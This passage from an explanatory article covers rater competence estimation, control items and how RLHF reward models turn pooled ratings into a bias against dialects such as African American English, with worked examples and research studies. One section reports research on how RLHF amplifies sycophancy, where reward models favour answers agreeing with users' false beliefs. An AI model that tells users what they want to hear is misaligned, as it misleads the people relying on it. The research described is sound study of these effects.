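Rearranging gives 2m − 1 = D₁D₂, so the match rate corrected for guessing equals the product of the two competences. With three raters, there are three such equations, which is enough to find all three competences.

Suppose raters A, B and C judge a set of dialect sentences. A and B give the same answer to 86 percent of them, A and C to 68 percent, and B and C to 66 percent. Corrected for guessing, the matches are 0.72, 0.36 and 0.32. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves A's competence squared:

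(0.72 × 0.36) / 0.32 = 0.81

A's competence is therefore 0.9, B's is 0.72 / 0.9 = 0.8, and C's is 0.36 / 0.9 = 0.4, so the developer can rank the raters without knowing the answer to any question.

The developer can then use these numbers to weight the votes. Allowing for lucky guesses, A gives the right answer 95 percent of the time, B 90 percent and C 70 percent. If A accepts a sentence and the other two reject it, a majority vote rejects it. The weighted calculation, which starts from even odds, gives a 48 percent chance that the sentence is good, so the developer knows it needs another opinion.

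Romney and colleagues tested the method on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false questions of general knowledge. The competences calculated from matches alone correlated at 0.93 with those calculated from the real answers. The method also recovered the correct answer to every question except one, for which most students wrongly thought the star of the film *Spartacus* was named Burton.

The method needs few people, which helps when a variety has few speakers. Romney and colleagues calculate that nine people with an average competence of 0.7 are enough to settle at least 95 percent of yes/no questions with 99 percent confidence. If average competence is 0.5, it takes 23 people. Both figures depend on the method's three assumptions.

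The method includes a test of those assumptions. If everyone draws on the same body of knowledge, one set of competences should explain nearly all the matches. Romney and colleagues check this with factor analysis, which separates the pattern of matches into components. The first component should be several times as large as the second, and nobody should have a negative value on the first. In the general knowledge test, the first component was about five times as large as the second.

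Romney and colleagues also tried the method on interviews in a Guatemalan town. When 24 people said which of 27 diseases were contagious, one component explained 69 percent of the variation and the next explained 8 percent. When the researchers asked which diseases needed "hot" or "cold" medicines, the first two components explained 23 and 20 percent, and 11 people had negative values. The researchers concluded that the townspeople did not share beliefs about hot and cold medicines. A developer could use the same test to check whether a panel has a common view of a dialect.

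### When most raters follow the standard

The test may give no warning if most raters judge by the standard. Suppose a panel judges 40 sentences. The standard and the dialect agree on 30 of them, and the other 10 are good only in the dialect. Two raters apply the standard's rules perfectly, and a speaker applies the dialect's rules perfectly.

The first two raters match on every sentence, so their corrected match is 1. Each matches the speaker on 30 of the 40 sentences, a corrected match of 0.5. Solving the equations gives the first two a competence of 1 and the speaker 0.5. The model's output then marks all ten dialect sentences as unacceptable and ranks the only person who judged them correctly as the worst rater.

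With one speaker and any number of raters like the first two, these competences explain every match exactly, so the test of assumptions detects no problem. Adding a second speaker doesn't help much. In a panel of two speakers and eight people who follow the standard, the first component is more than six times as large as the second, and nobody has a negative value. By that measure, the panel looks more united than the students did.

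The method did find what most of the panel believes, but the developer wanted to know about the dialect and most of the panel answered about the standard. The *Spartacus* question failed for the same reason. Romney and colleagues acknowledge that the model works poorly when people "know" wrong answers, and say that it does not apply to personal preferences. *The Metanym Game* (2026), which describes a language-model benchmark with no answer key, similarly warns that agreement on matters of taste reflects convention, and that weighting judges by it "would launder conformity into competence".

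Later versions of the theory allow for more than one correct answer. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) describes models that can find several groups, each with its own consensus. Such a model might separate speakers of the variety from people who follow the standard, or speakers in one town from those in another. The developer would need judgments from several people in each group for the model to find the groups, and would still have to work out which group was which.

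### Estimating each rater's errors

Cultural consensus theory gives each rater a single competence, but raters can be unreliable in a particular direction. An outsider may reject almost every dialect sentence, and so catch most of the bad ones but also reject most of the good ones. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a method that can account for this, originally developed to combine conflicting medical records about the same patient.

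For yes/no judgments, the method estimates how often each rater rejects a good sentence and how often they accept a bad one. It starts with a rough guess at the right answers, such as the majority vote, and calculates each rater's two error rates against that guess. It then uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

In the voting example above, outsiders reject 60 percent of good sentences. Suppose they also reject 90 percent of bad ones, while a speaker rejects 5 percent of good sentences and 90 percent of bad ones. Half of all the sentences are good. Two outsiders reject a sentence and a speaker accepts it:

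- If it is good, the chance of these answers is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.342.
- If it is bad, the chance is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081.

The probability that the sentence is good is 0.342 / (0.342 + 0.081), or about 81 percent. This result differs from the majority judgment because a rejection from someone who rejects most sentences carries little information.

Low agreement therefore doesn't always make ratings useless. Passonneau and Carpenter used the method to label the meanings of 45 English words in context, with up to 25 online workers judging each example. It produced high-confidence labels for most examples, even for words that had produced low agreement among trained annotators, and collecting them cost less than half as much as the conventional approach. But the workers chose from a list of dictionary meanings, and the data showed no signs of anyone deliberately giving wrong answers.

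The calculation above also assumed known error rates. When the method has to estimate them from a panel made up mostly of outsiders, its first guess will contain the outsiders' mistakes. It may then rate the outsiders as accurate and the speaker as careless. Passonneau and Carpenter say that when too many raters are adversarial, the method "cannot separate the truth from the lies". Raters who honestly apply the wrong standard can have much the same effect.

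Dawid and Skene's method is better than a single competence score when raters have different biases, but both need information from outside the panel. A developer could supply some sentences with known answers, or start with the error rates of a few people who appear, from other evidence, to know the dialect.

### Control items

A control item is a sentence whose answer the developer already knows, mixed in with the sentences to be judged. Abdul-Mageed and colleagues gave each rater 35 practice tweets before the main task. Ten came from the rater's country, according to an earlier dataset that native speakers had checked. Five were in Modern Standard Arabic, and the remaining 20 came from ten other countries.

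The controls were most useful for finding people who had misunderstood the question. One Algerian rejected all five standard tweets because he thought he was being asked how Algerians usually write. A Syrian answered "not sure" to four of the five because she thought only a Syrian could have written a valid tweet. Both raters gave sensible answers to the question they thought they had been asked, but a developer who scored the controls automatically might have dismissed them.

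All three Algerian raters rejected three tweets that the answer key, taken from the earlier dataset, classed as Algerian. The organizers in charge of quality spoke Egyptian Arabic and couldn't tell whether the raters or the dataset was wrong. They inspected each batch themselves instead of accepting or rejecting anyone's work automatically.

For a dialect, the controls should include bad sentences that look like dialect, as Jamieson's Shetland test did with "Do no touch them!" Someone who approves of anything unusual will pass a test made up only of good dialect sentences. Controls for habitual "be" might look like this:

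| Sentence | Expected answer | What a different answer may mean |
|---|---|---|
| "She be working late most nights" | Good African American English | The rater doesn't know the form or is judging by the standard |
| "She be working late right now" | Bad under the usual rule | The rater recognizes the form but not the rule, or knows a use that the rule omits |
| "She working late right now" | Good African American English | The rater objects to the missing "is" |
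| "Late be she working nights most" | Bad in any variety | The rater isn't paying attention |

One wrong answer is weak evidence about a judge's accuracy, and even a long test leaves some doubt. A judge who gets 80 of 100 control items right may have a true accuracy anywhere from the low 70s to the high 80s in percent.

If no grammar exists, the developer has to get the answers to control items from speakers. One way is to take sentences that people have said, alter some of them, and keep only the items on which several well-vetted speakers agree. Those speakers should come from more than one place and judge the sentences separately. The controls will be only as good as the speakers who chose them, but the group is small enough for the developer to interview at length.

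Repeating some items shows whether raters answer consistently. Romney and colleagues describe a study by James Boster, who asked Aguaruna people to name manioc plants in a garden. Those who agreed most with other people also gave the most consistent answers when he asked again. Inconsistency is a good reason to doubt a rater, but repeating items won't identify someone who always applies the rule taught in school.

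### Speech, word lists and rewriting

Recordings of conversation provide evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's judgment. If a rater rejects a construction that several local people use in ordinary conversation, the rater is probably wrong about the dialect or comes from a place where people speak differently. A developer could include transcribed remarks among the test sentences and see which raters reject them. The transcriber needs to know the dialect, since the Philadelphia court reporters often transcribed grammatical sentences as different ones.

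Recordings are less useful for checking a rater who accepts a construction that nobody in them uses, because the construction may just be rare, like the "after" perfect in Belfast. The developer also has to know who is speaking. Abdul-Mageed and colleagues selected dialect tweets by the sender's location. Egyptian raters judged that 71 of the 75 tweets from Egypt could be Egyptian, but Tunisian raters judged that only 37 of the 75 from Tunisia could be Tunisian.

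Lists of local words can mislead, although they seem to offer an easier check. In 2025, Keleg and colleagues tested published lists of supposedly distinctive Arabic words. Sixty tweets contained a word from one of the Egyptian lists, but raters considered only 36 of them possible in Egypt and 21 exclusively Egyptian. One word on the list, *ḥadd*, means "someone" in Egyptian Arabic and "limit" in Standard Arabic, so it can appear in a tweet from anywhere.

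A developer can also ask raters to write sentences. The Algerian who misunderstood the question wrote his own versions of some of the standard tweets, in words that sounded more natural to him. These showed the organizers the kind of Arabic he had in mind, which a "no" could not have done. A developer could likewise ask a rater who rejects "She be working late" to rewrite it. "She is working late" suggests that the rater misread "be", while "She usually works late" suggests that they understood it and preferred standard English.

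Production tasks also have weaknesses. People often leave out optional dialect forms, as in Limburg, so a rater who omits them from a rewrite may still know them. Many people have never written their dialect, and a rater working online could ask a chatbot for the answer. A short spoken task avoids these last two problems. The rater could retell a story or explain a rejected sentence aloud to another speaker, who can ask what the rater would say instead.

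## How a reward model turns ratings into a preference

A developer who has identified which raters know a dialect can still lose that information in training, because the usual method pools all raters' choices regardless of who made them. If raters moderately prefer the standard variety, a language model trained on the resulting rewards can end up almost never writing the dialect.

### From choices to rewards

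Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the version that AI developers use. If answer A has reward a and answer B has reward b, the probability P that a rater chooses A is:

P = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a))

Here exp(x) means e (about 2.718) to the power x. The chance that raters choose A depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If the rewards are equal, raters choose A half the time. If A's reward is higher by 1, they choose it 73 percent of the time, and if it is higher by 2, 88 percent. Adding 10 to both rewards does not change these percentages, so the rewards, like any forced choice, do not show whether either answer is good.

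Training works backwards from the choices to the rewards that make those choices most probable. For a single pair that many raters have compared, the best-fitting gap is the logarithm of the odds:

a − b = ln(P / (1 − P))

A real reward model is a neural network that fits many pairs at once, so it may not match any one of them exactly.

The formula assumes that all raters share the same preferences, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out. Suppose a share s of the ratings comes from speakers of a dialect and the rest from outsiders. The pooled data then show:

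P = s × (speakers' rate) + (1 − s) × (outsiders' rate)

The reward model receives the prompt and the answer but not the rater's identity, so it can only fit the pooled rate. *PEBS* (2026), which proposes a correction for each rater, describes the result as a fit to an average rater who may not resemble anyone in the pool.

Some versions of the model let raters differ in how consistently they choose the better answer. But these versions still assume that everyone agrees on which answer is better, so if most raters are outsiders, a speaker who disagrees with them would again look careless.

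### From rewards to a new model

The developer next trains the language model to earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and helps preserve some variety in its answers. Its strength is a number called β (beta), and training aims to maximize:

average reward − β × average of ln(new probability / old probability)

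At the best possible result, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. Making an answer more likely gains its reward but costs β × ln(new/old), plus a constant. Reward minus β × ln(new/old) must therefore be the same for every answer, and rearranging gives:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". For a choice between a dialect answer and a standard one, the constant cancels out. Substituting the Bradley–Terry gap then gives a simple rule:

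new odds of dialect = old odds × (raters' odds of choosing dialect)^(1/β)

When β is 1, training multiplies the starting odds by the raters' odds. When β is 0.5, it multiplies them by the square of the raters' odds, and when β is 0.1, by the tenth power. A smaller β, meaning a weaker penalty, therefore exaggerates the raters' preference. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from Rafailov and colleagues, trains on preference data without a separate reward model. It has the same optimum, so pooling has the same effect.

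### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Raters compare pairs of answers with the same content, one in standard English and one in a dialect. Raters who don't speak the dialect supply 90 percent of the ratings and choose the standard version 70 percent of the time. Dialect speakers supply the other 10 percent and choose the standard version 40 percent of the time. The starting model writes 30 percent of its answers in the dialect.

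The pooled rate for the standard is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.67, so the reward gap is ln(0.67/0.33) = 0.71. The starting odds of dialect are 0.3/0.7 = 0.43. With β at 0.5, training multiplies these odds by exp(−0.71/0.5) = 0.24. This lowers them to 0.104, so dialect's share falls from 30 percent to about 9 percent.

| Ratings used | Chose the standard | Standard's lead in reward | Dialect share, β = 1 | Dialect share, β = 0.5 | Dialect share, β = 0.1 |
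|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's, pooled | 67% | 0.71 | 17% | 9% | 0.04% |
| Speakers' only | 40% | −0.41 | 39% | 49% | 96% |

Raters chose the dialect in a third of all comparisons, but the model trained on their ratings with β at 0.1 writes it in only about one answer in 2,800. Training on only the speakers' ratings makes the model favour the dialect instead, but still exaggerates the raters' preference. Speakers chose the standard in two comparisons out of five, and the model trained on their ratings at the same β writes it only 4 percent of the time.

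Several studies have found that dialect speakers themselves often prefer a chatbot to use the standard. If the speakers in this example chose the standard 55 percent of the time, training on their ratings alone would cut the dialect share from 30 to 22 percent at β = 0.5.

The result depends on both the ratings and how often the starting model wrote the dialect. If it did so only 1 percent of the time, the original speakers' ratings would raise that to just 2 percent at β = 0.5. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that the starting model has this influence even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. In the extreme case, which the paper calls preference collapse, a minority preference practically disappears. In a comparison of random pairs of answers from two small language models, the starting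 model often gave one answer nearly all the probability, while the reward model was much less one-sided.

The example depends on three assumptions:

- The two answers have equal content. More mistakes in the dialect answers would widen the gap.
- Nothing in the prompt indicates a dialect, so the same gap applies to every user.
- Training reaches the optimum. Developers often stop early, which leaves the model somewhere between its starting point and the figures in the table.

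There is experimental evidence for this kind of amplification, although not for dialect. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, studied models' tendency to agree with users' false beliefs. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the false belief and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. On about 30 to 40 percent of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of answers rose, the kept answers agreed with the user more often on the prompts where agreeing answers had the higher average score, and less often on the others.

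Selecting the highest-scoring of several answers would also remove dialect quickly. If the standard version always scores a little higher, a developer who keeps one answer out of four will get dialect only when all four are in dialect. If 30 percent of answers are in dialect to start with, that happens 0.8 percent of the time (0.3 to the fourth power).

### What a dialect prompt changes

A reward model scores an answer together with its prompt, so it can learn to favour dialect answers to dialect prompts and standard answers to others, but only if the preference data contain dialect prompts. In the example, if speakers had rated answers to dialect prompts, the reward model could learn the speakers' gap of −0.41 for those prompts.

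Without them, a dialect prompt may still make the starting model more likely to reply in dialect. If the starting model replied in dialect to 80 percent of such prompts and the reward model applied the pooled gap of 0.71, training would reduce that share to 49 percent at β = 0.5 and to 0.3 percent at β = 0.1.

Dialect prompts are rare in published preference data. *Answering in the User's Variety* reports that dialect-recognition software flagged 0.81 percent of the prompts used for the open model OLMo 2 7B and 0.64 percent of those used for Tülu 3, another open model. The true shares may be lower, because the software tends to flag prompts that contain no dialect.

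The researchers then added pairs to the data for a smaller model, OLMo 2 1B. In each new pair, the winning reply restated the losing one in African American English or Singlish. Adding 20,000 pairs, which made up 14 percent of the data, had no detectable effect on how much the model matched users' dialects. Adding 60,000, a third of the data, increased matching in all four training runs, but the model also began using dialect features with people who wrote standard English. In some runs, its Singlish replies were far denser in dialect features than the users' own messages.

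A second set of pairs worked better because it included cases where the dialect reply should lose, either because the reply used too much dialect or because the user had written in standard English. The model then matched users more closely, with no detectable increase in dialect for standard English users. The researchers constructed these pairs instead of collecting human ratings, and they tested them on only one small model. But the result suggests that a developer who only adds more pairs in which the dialect reply wins may teach a model to use the dialect with everyone.

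### What pooled ratings hide

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe the rater's identity as hidden context, which is information that affects a choice but is not given to the reward model. Their example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grants less often, which slightly helps the majority but seriously harms students who need the money.

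A comparison records which answer someone preferred but not how strongly, so an outsider who finds the standard version slightly easier to read counts as much as a speaker who finds it patronizing. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when context is hidden, no method can always recover people's average strength of preference from comparisons alone, however many there are.

They also prove that, if raters compare every pair of answers equally often, the reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of beating the others. With more than two versions, the one most raters like best can lose. In another invented example, 60 percent of the ratings come from speakers, who like the full dialect version best, the standard second, and a light version with a few dialect words last because it sounds fake. The other 40 percent come from outsiders,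 who like the standard best, the light version second and the full dialect last.

| Version | Beats full dialect | Beats standard | Beats light dialect | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dialect | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Standard | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Light dialect | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Most raters prefer the full dialect to either alternative, but the standard gets the highest reward because everyone prefers it to the light version. Without the light version, the full dialect would get the highest reward. A developer who includes many poor imitations of a dialect among the answers can therefore raise the standard's reward, even if most raters speak the dialect and like the real version.

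### Familiar text and favourite words

Even raters who all speak the variety might favour the standard, because they have read much more of it. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, tested whether raters prefer familiar text in general. They took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had scored as equally correct and measured how probable each answer was under a base model, which has had no preference training. Raters tended to call the more probable answer more helpful. As the difference in probability went from one standard deviation below average to one above, an answer's chance of being rated more helpful rose by 17 to 19 percentage points.

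This preference compounds the effect of the starting model. If the reward includes a bonus of α × ln(old probability) for familiarity, the optimum becomes:

new probability ∝ old probability^(1 + α/β) × exp(other reward / β)

When α equals β, training squares the starting odds. A dialect share of 30 percent (odds of 3 to 7) falls to 16 percent (9 to 49), even if raters have no other reason to prefer the standard variety. More ratings would not remove the bias, as *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out.

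Zhang and colleagues give good evidence for the preference, but they did not test dialect answers, so their results don't show how large the effect on dialect would be. Differences in clarity between equally correct answers may also explain some of the preference. They measured α as 0.57 and 0.65 using the average probability per token (a word or part of a word), but the formula uses the probability of the whole answer, so a developer can't insert these values directly.

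Raters' tastes may also explain why chatbots overuse particular words. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) compared how two versions of the model Llama 3.2 continued 9,853 medical abstracts. The base version used the verb "underscore" 4.3 times per million words, and the version with preference training used it 124.9 times. Juzek and Ward also asked 400 people to choose between paired abstracts with similar content. They recruited mostly from African countries because AI companies often hire raters in the Global South. Participants chose the abstract with more of the overused words 52.4 percent of the time.

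Under Bradley–Terry, a 52.4 percent preference corresponds to a reward gap of only 0.10. With β at 0.1, that gap still multiplies the odds of the preferred option by 2.6. A preference too small for most raters to notice could therefore visibly change a model's vocabulary.

The link to human feedback is plausible but not proven. The two versions of Llama also differ in other training, and the researchers excluded nearly half of the participants, most for failing attention checks. The use of "nuanced" rose more than that of any other word, but when the word-heavy abstract contained it, participants chose that abstract only 46.6 percent of the time. Some commentators have suggested that the overused words are common in the raters' own varieties of English, but Juzek and Ward say follow-up research has not confirmed this.

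### Remedies and their costs

A developer can change whose ratings count, which prompts they apply to, or what raters judge. The table shows several remedies applied to the first invented example, with a starting share of 30 percent and β = 0.5.

| Remedy | Dialect share after training | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | – |
| Count each speaker's rating 18 times | 30% | A few people have great influence |
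| Train a separate reward for each group | 49% with the speakers' reward, 7% with the outsiders' | Needs many ratings from speakers and a way to choose the reward for each user |
| Send dialect prompts to speakers | 49% for dialect prompts, 7% for others | Needs dialect prompts and a reliable way to find them |
| Have only speakers rate the language, and rate content separately | 49% if language has full weight, 30% if it has none | More questions, and someone must set the weight |
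| Match the raters' proportions | 33% | A different training method, which does not fix pooling |

Giving speakers' ratings more weight is the simplest change, but a moderate increase achieves little. The reward gap disappears only when their ratings carry two thirds of the total weight, because 2/3 × 40 percent + 1/3 × 70 percent = 50 percent. If speakers supply a tenth of the ratings, each of their ratings has to count as much as 18 others. By a standard formula for weighted samples, 1,000 ratings weighted this way are about as informative as 219 equally weighted ones. They are even less informative if a few speakers supplied many ratings each.

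Hiring more outsiders does not help, because a bias that most of them share would remain even if they all worked independently. When raters' judgments shift together because they work under the same conditions, the estimate also becomes less precise. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) calculate in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide only about as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation of 0.1 is an illustration, as nobody has measured the real figure for people who rate AI output.

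The right weights also depend on why the developer is collecting ratings. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes raters who supply evidence that designers lack from raters who have authority to decide on behalf of the public. When ratings serve as evidence about what is natural in a dialect, its speakers deserve extra weight because they know more about it. If raters instead represent the whole public on how a chatbot should write, weighting by population could leave those speakers with a small share of the total weight.

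Training separate rewards avoids forcing the groups to compromise. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, separated groups with different preferences during reward training. In a controlled test without noise, accuracy rose from 46.9 to 67.9 percent, and the gap between the best- and worst-served groups shrank from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. Real ratings are noisier, and a small group's reward can be very uncertain. If the speakers' 40 percent came from 100 independent ratings, the 95 percent margin of error would be nearly 10 points. At β = 0.5, the resulting dialect share could be from about 31 to 69 percent.

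The developer also has to decide whose reward model to use for each user. Guessing from ethnicity or location would repeat recruiters' mistakes, so letting users choose is safer. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) goes further and argues for learning each person's preferences. This would suit speakers who want standard English in email and dialect in messages to friends, but new users would have to supply ratings before it worked.

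Routing only dialect prompts to speakers uses their time more efficiently, because outsiders can still rate answers to standard prompts. But this requires software to find the dialect prompts. Because they are so rare, wrongly flagging even a small share of standard prompts could fill the speakers' queue with answers that outsiders could rate. Asking speakers to write the prompts themselves would avoid this. Routing also misses requests that are written in the standard but ask for dialogue in a dialect, so speakers would need to rate the answers to those too.

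Matching the raters' proportions keeps a model from exaggerating their preference. Xiao and colleagues replace the usual penalty with one that rewards variety, so that a model's answers should occur in the proportions the reward model predicts. In the example, the model would answer in dialect 33 percent of the time with pooled ratings and 60 percent with speakers' ratings, whatever share it started with. Their practical version reduced a measure of mismatch by 29 and 41 percent in tests on two models. At one setting, however, the larger model's answers were about twice as long as with the standard method. Matching also preserves the outsiders' influence on the pooled rate.

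Rating language separately from content is the only one of these remedies that addresses why a rater rejected an answer. One group can judge which answer is more accurate and useful, while speakers judge which is more natural in the dialect. A reward model trained on the first group's ratings is less likely to treat habitual "be" as a sign of factual mistakes. People who dislike a dialect may still judge content written in it more harshly. To reduce this bias, a developer could have speakers translate both answers into the standard variety before anyone rates the content, though this would take more of the speakers' time.

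Siththaranjan and colleagues provide related evidence for keeping the questions separate. They used a public dataset in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, and tested reward models on prompts designed to elicit dangerous answers. A model trained only on harmlessness ratings scored the dangerous answer higher 3.7 percent of the time, compared with 25.1 percent for a model trained on both kinds of rating without labels to distinguish them. But the harmlessness model did no better than chance at identifying which ordinary answers were helpful, so a developer would need both a harmlessness score and a helpfulness score, and a rule for combining them.

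As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer. A wide range can be a sign that raters disagree for a reason nobody recorded. Choosing answers by the low end of the range cut the 25.1 percent to 13.4 percent in their best test. But this cautious rule could work against dialect answers. If speakers rate a dialect answer very high and outsiders rate it very low, while everyone finds the standard version tolerable, the rule will select the standard version.

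A cheaper option is to correct the reward directly. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from answers that agree with a user's mistake, and a developer could similarly add 0.71 to the reward of every dialect answer to cancel the gap in the example. This requires software that detects dialect, and training may favor text that the software wrongly labels as dialect. When Painter and colleagues rewarded models for using dialect features, the training method that produced the most features was not the one whose text a separate classifier most often identified as Indian or Australian English. Speakers would need to check new outputs for exaggerated dialect during training.

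## Evidence of bias in ratings, reward models and outputs

The 0.71 reward gap in that example is invented. Researchers have looked for real gaps, mostly in studies of African American English, and have found some in raters' labels, reward models' scores and finished chatbots' replies. The evidence is stronger for some of these stages than for others, and none of the main studies follows one set of dialect ratings from the raters to a finished chatbot.

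### Raters and toxicity labels

The best evidence about raters comes from toxicity labels, which developers use to train software that filters abusive posts. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two collections of tweets labelled by paid online workers. One contains about 25,000 tweets marked as hate speech, offensive or neither, and the other about 100,000 marked as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these. The researchers used software to estimate from each tweet's words how likely it was to be in African American English. Workers more often labelled tweets with higher estimates as offensive in the first collection (a correlation of 0.42) and abusive in the second (0.35).

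Software trained on these labels was even more likely to call tweets offensive. Among tweets that workers had not called offensive, a classifier trained on the first collection marked 46 percent of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9 percent of those in English typical of white users. On a separate collection of millions of tweets, it gave tweets in African American English an average 38.7 percent chance of being offensive, compared with 18.5 percent for the others.

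These figures do not prove that workers disliked the dialect. The first collection came from searches for about 1,000 terms listed in a hate speech database, so it probably contains a lot of swearing. In African American English, "I saw his ass yesterday" can simply mean "I saw him yesterday". Perspective, a toxicity-scoring tool from Google's parent company, scored the first sentence 95 percent and the second 6 percent. A worker with no opinion of the dialect can still penalize its speakers by marking "ass" as offensive wherever it appears, because they often use the word harmlessly.

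Sap and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which the tweets stayed the same and the information about them changed. They collected new labels for 1,351 tweets from three separate groups of workers. One group saw only the tweet. Another also saw which dialect the software had identified, with instructions to treat it as a clue to the author's race. The instructions for the third group asked workers to consider the author's likely race directly. For tweets in African American English, the workers gave these answers when asked whether the tweet could offend anyone:

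| What workers knew | Yes | Maybe | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the tweet | 42.5% | 25.1% | 32.3% |
| The likely dialect | 33.1% | 22.7% | 44.1% |
| The author's likely race | 30.1% | 28.4% | 41.4% |

Knowing the dialect lowered the share of "yes" answers by more than nine percentage points. This is good evidence that the labels depend partly on what raters know, but the experiment does not show why. Workers may have understood the tweets better or wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. Knowing the dialect did not significantly change whether workers said the tweets offended them personally, although thinking about the author's race did. About three quarters of the workers were white.

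*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes another 2019 study, in which Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets, and all five classifiers predicted abuse more often in African American English. In *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (2024), Resende, Nery and colleagues found that automatic tools gave higher toxicity scores to people who used many African American English expressions, even when they were talking about nearly the same subject as others. Their data included two collections of spoken interviews, which are less likely to be full of abuse than tweets collected by searching for hateful terms.

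### Raters' beliefs, background and training

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) examined which raters give the harsh labels. To separate dialect from swearing, they chose five posts in African American English that they classed as neither vulgar nor anti-Black, such as one beginning "ain't no problem in cutting ppl off", though another of the five arguably contains a respelled swear word. They mixed these with five vulgar posts and five anti-Black ones, and 641 Americans rated all 15. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six raters for each post: two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black people.

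Participants also answered questions about their beliefs, including racist beliefs such as denying that racial inequality exists. People who scored high on racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic. More conservative participants showed the same pattern. For the anti-Black posts in the first study, the correlation between racist beliefs and offensiveness ratings was −0.51.

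Subtracting each person's average rating, as Linzen and Oseki did, would not remove this bias. These raters were harsh about one kind of post and lenient about another, so their averages might look normal. The study does not prove that the beliefs caused the ratings, because people with different beliefs also differ in other ways, including how much African American English they have heard.

Hiring by race would not reliably solve the problem, since two studies together show that a rater's race does not predict whether that rater will be strict or lenient. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023) found that Black participants rated the same comments as more offensive than every other racial group did. But in *ModelCitizens* (2025), Black raters gave content about Black people lower toxicity ratings than raters from outside the group did. Neither study tested dialect, so the results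 do not show how Black raters would judge "I saw his ass yesterday".

*Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) examined dialect and group membership together by having 12 annotators label the emotions in tweets. Annotators from within the community found more of nearly every emotion, whether or not a tweet contained much dialect. The exception was disgust, which outsiders found more often in strongly dialectal tweets. The annotators agreed poorly overall (average kappa 0.32), so the difference between the groups is only a rough guide to how any one person will label a tweet.

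Some raters know that they don't understand the dialect. *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (2024) includes comments from four annotators of toxic language. One who had no written criteria rated their confidence at 2 out of 5 because "many African American English I found hard to understand accurately". Two others, who had written criteria and five hours of training, rated theirs at 4 and 4.5. Training can increase confidence without increasing accuracy, but asking raters how confident they are can at least show a developer which labels to send to someone else.

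Changing the answer options could also help. The annotation form for *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) lets people mark a tweet as having "potentially toxic wording, but non-toxic meaning". That accurately describes "I saw his ass yesterday", but a rater who can choose only "offensive" or "not offensive" can't say so.

The toxicity studies provide strong evidence that raters' knowledge and attitudes affect toxicity labels. The evidence is weaker for preference data, because the studies did not test comparisons between chatbot answers, and people making those comparisons are usually looking for the more helpful answer. The findings apply most directly when developers ask raters which answer is less harmful, because those raters are also looking for offensive language.

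### Seventeen reward models

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models have a similar bias. They chose 17 public models that scored well on RewardBench, a standard test that pairs each prompt with a better and a worse answer. Twelve were ordinary reward models, and the other five were language models trained with DPO, for which researchers can calculate a reward by comparing an answer's probability before and after that training.

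The main test material was RewardBench, which is almost entirely in standard English. Removing programming questions left 1,843 prompts, each with two answers. The researchers translated everything into African American English with software that applies ten grammar rules, such as leaving out "is", and then ten rules for respelling words to imitate pronunciation. In earlier studies, speakers of the variety accepted at least 91.4 percent of the changes made by each grammar rule. They rated the respelled text 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural.

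Mire and colleagues also used 2,365 human-written pairs, mostly tweets in African American English with translations into standard English. The tweets were not responses to prompts, so the researchers gave the reward models an empty prompt with each one.

In the table, an effect size is the average difference between two scores divided by a measure of how much scores vary. About 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large.

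| Test | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the better of two answers | Translated | Accuracy 1 to 7 points lower in African American English; significant for 12 models |
| Score both versions of the same answer | Translated | All 17 favoured the standard version (0.44 to 1.03) |
| Score both versions of the same text | Human-written | 6 favoured the standard (up to 0.34), 9 the dialect (up to 0.65), 2 neither |
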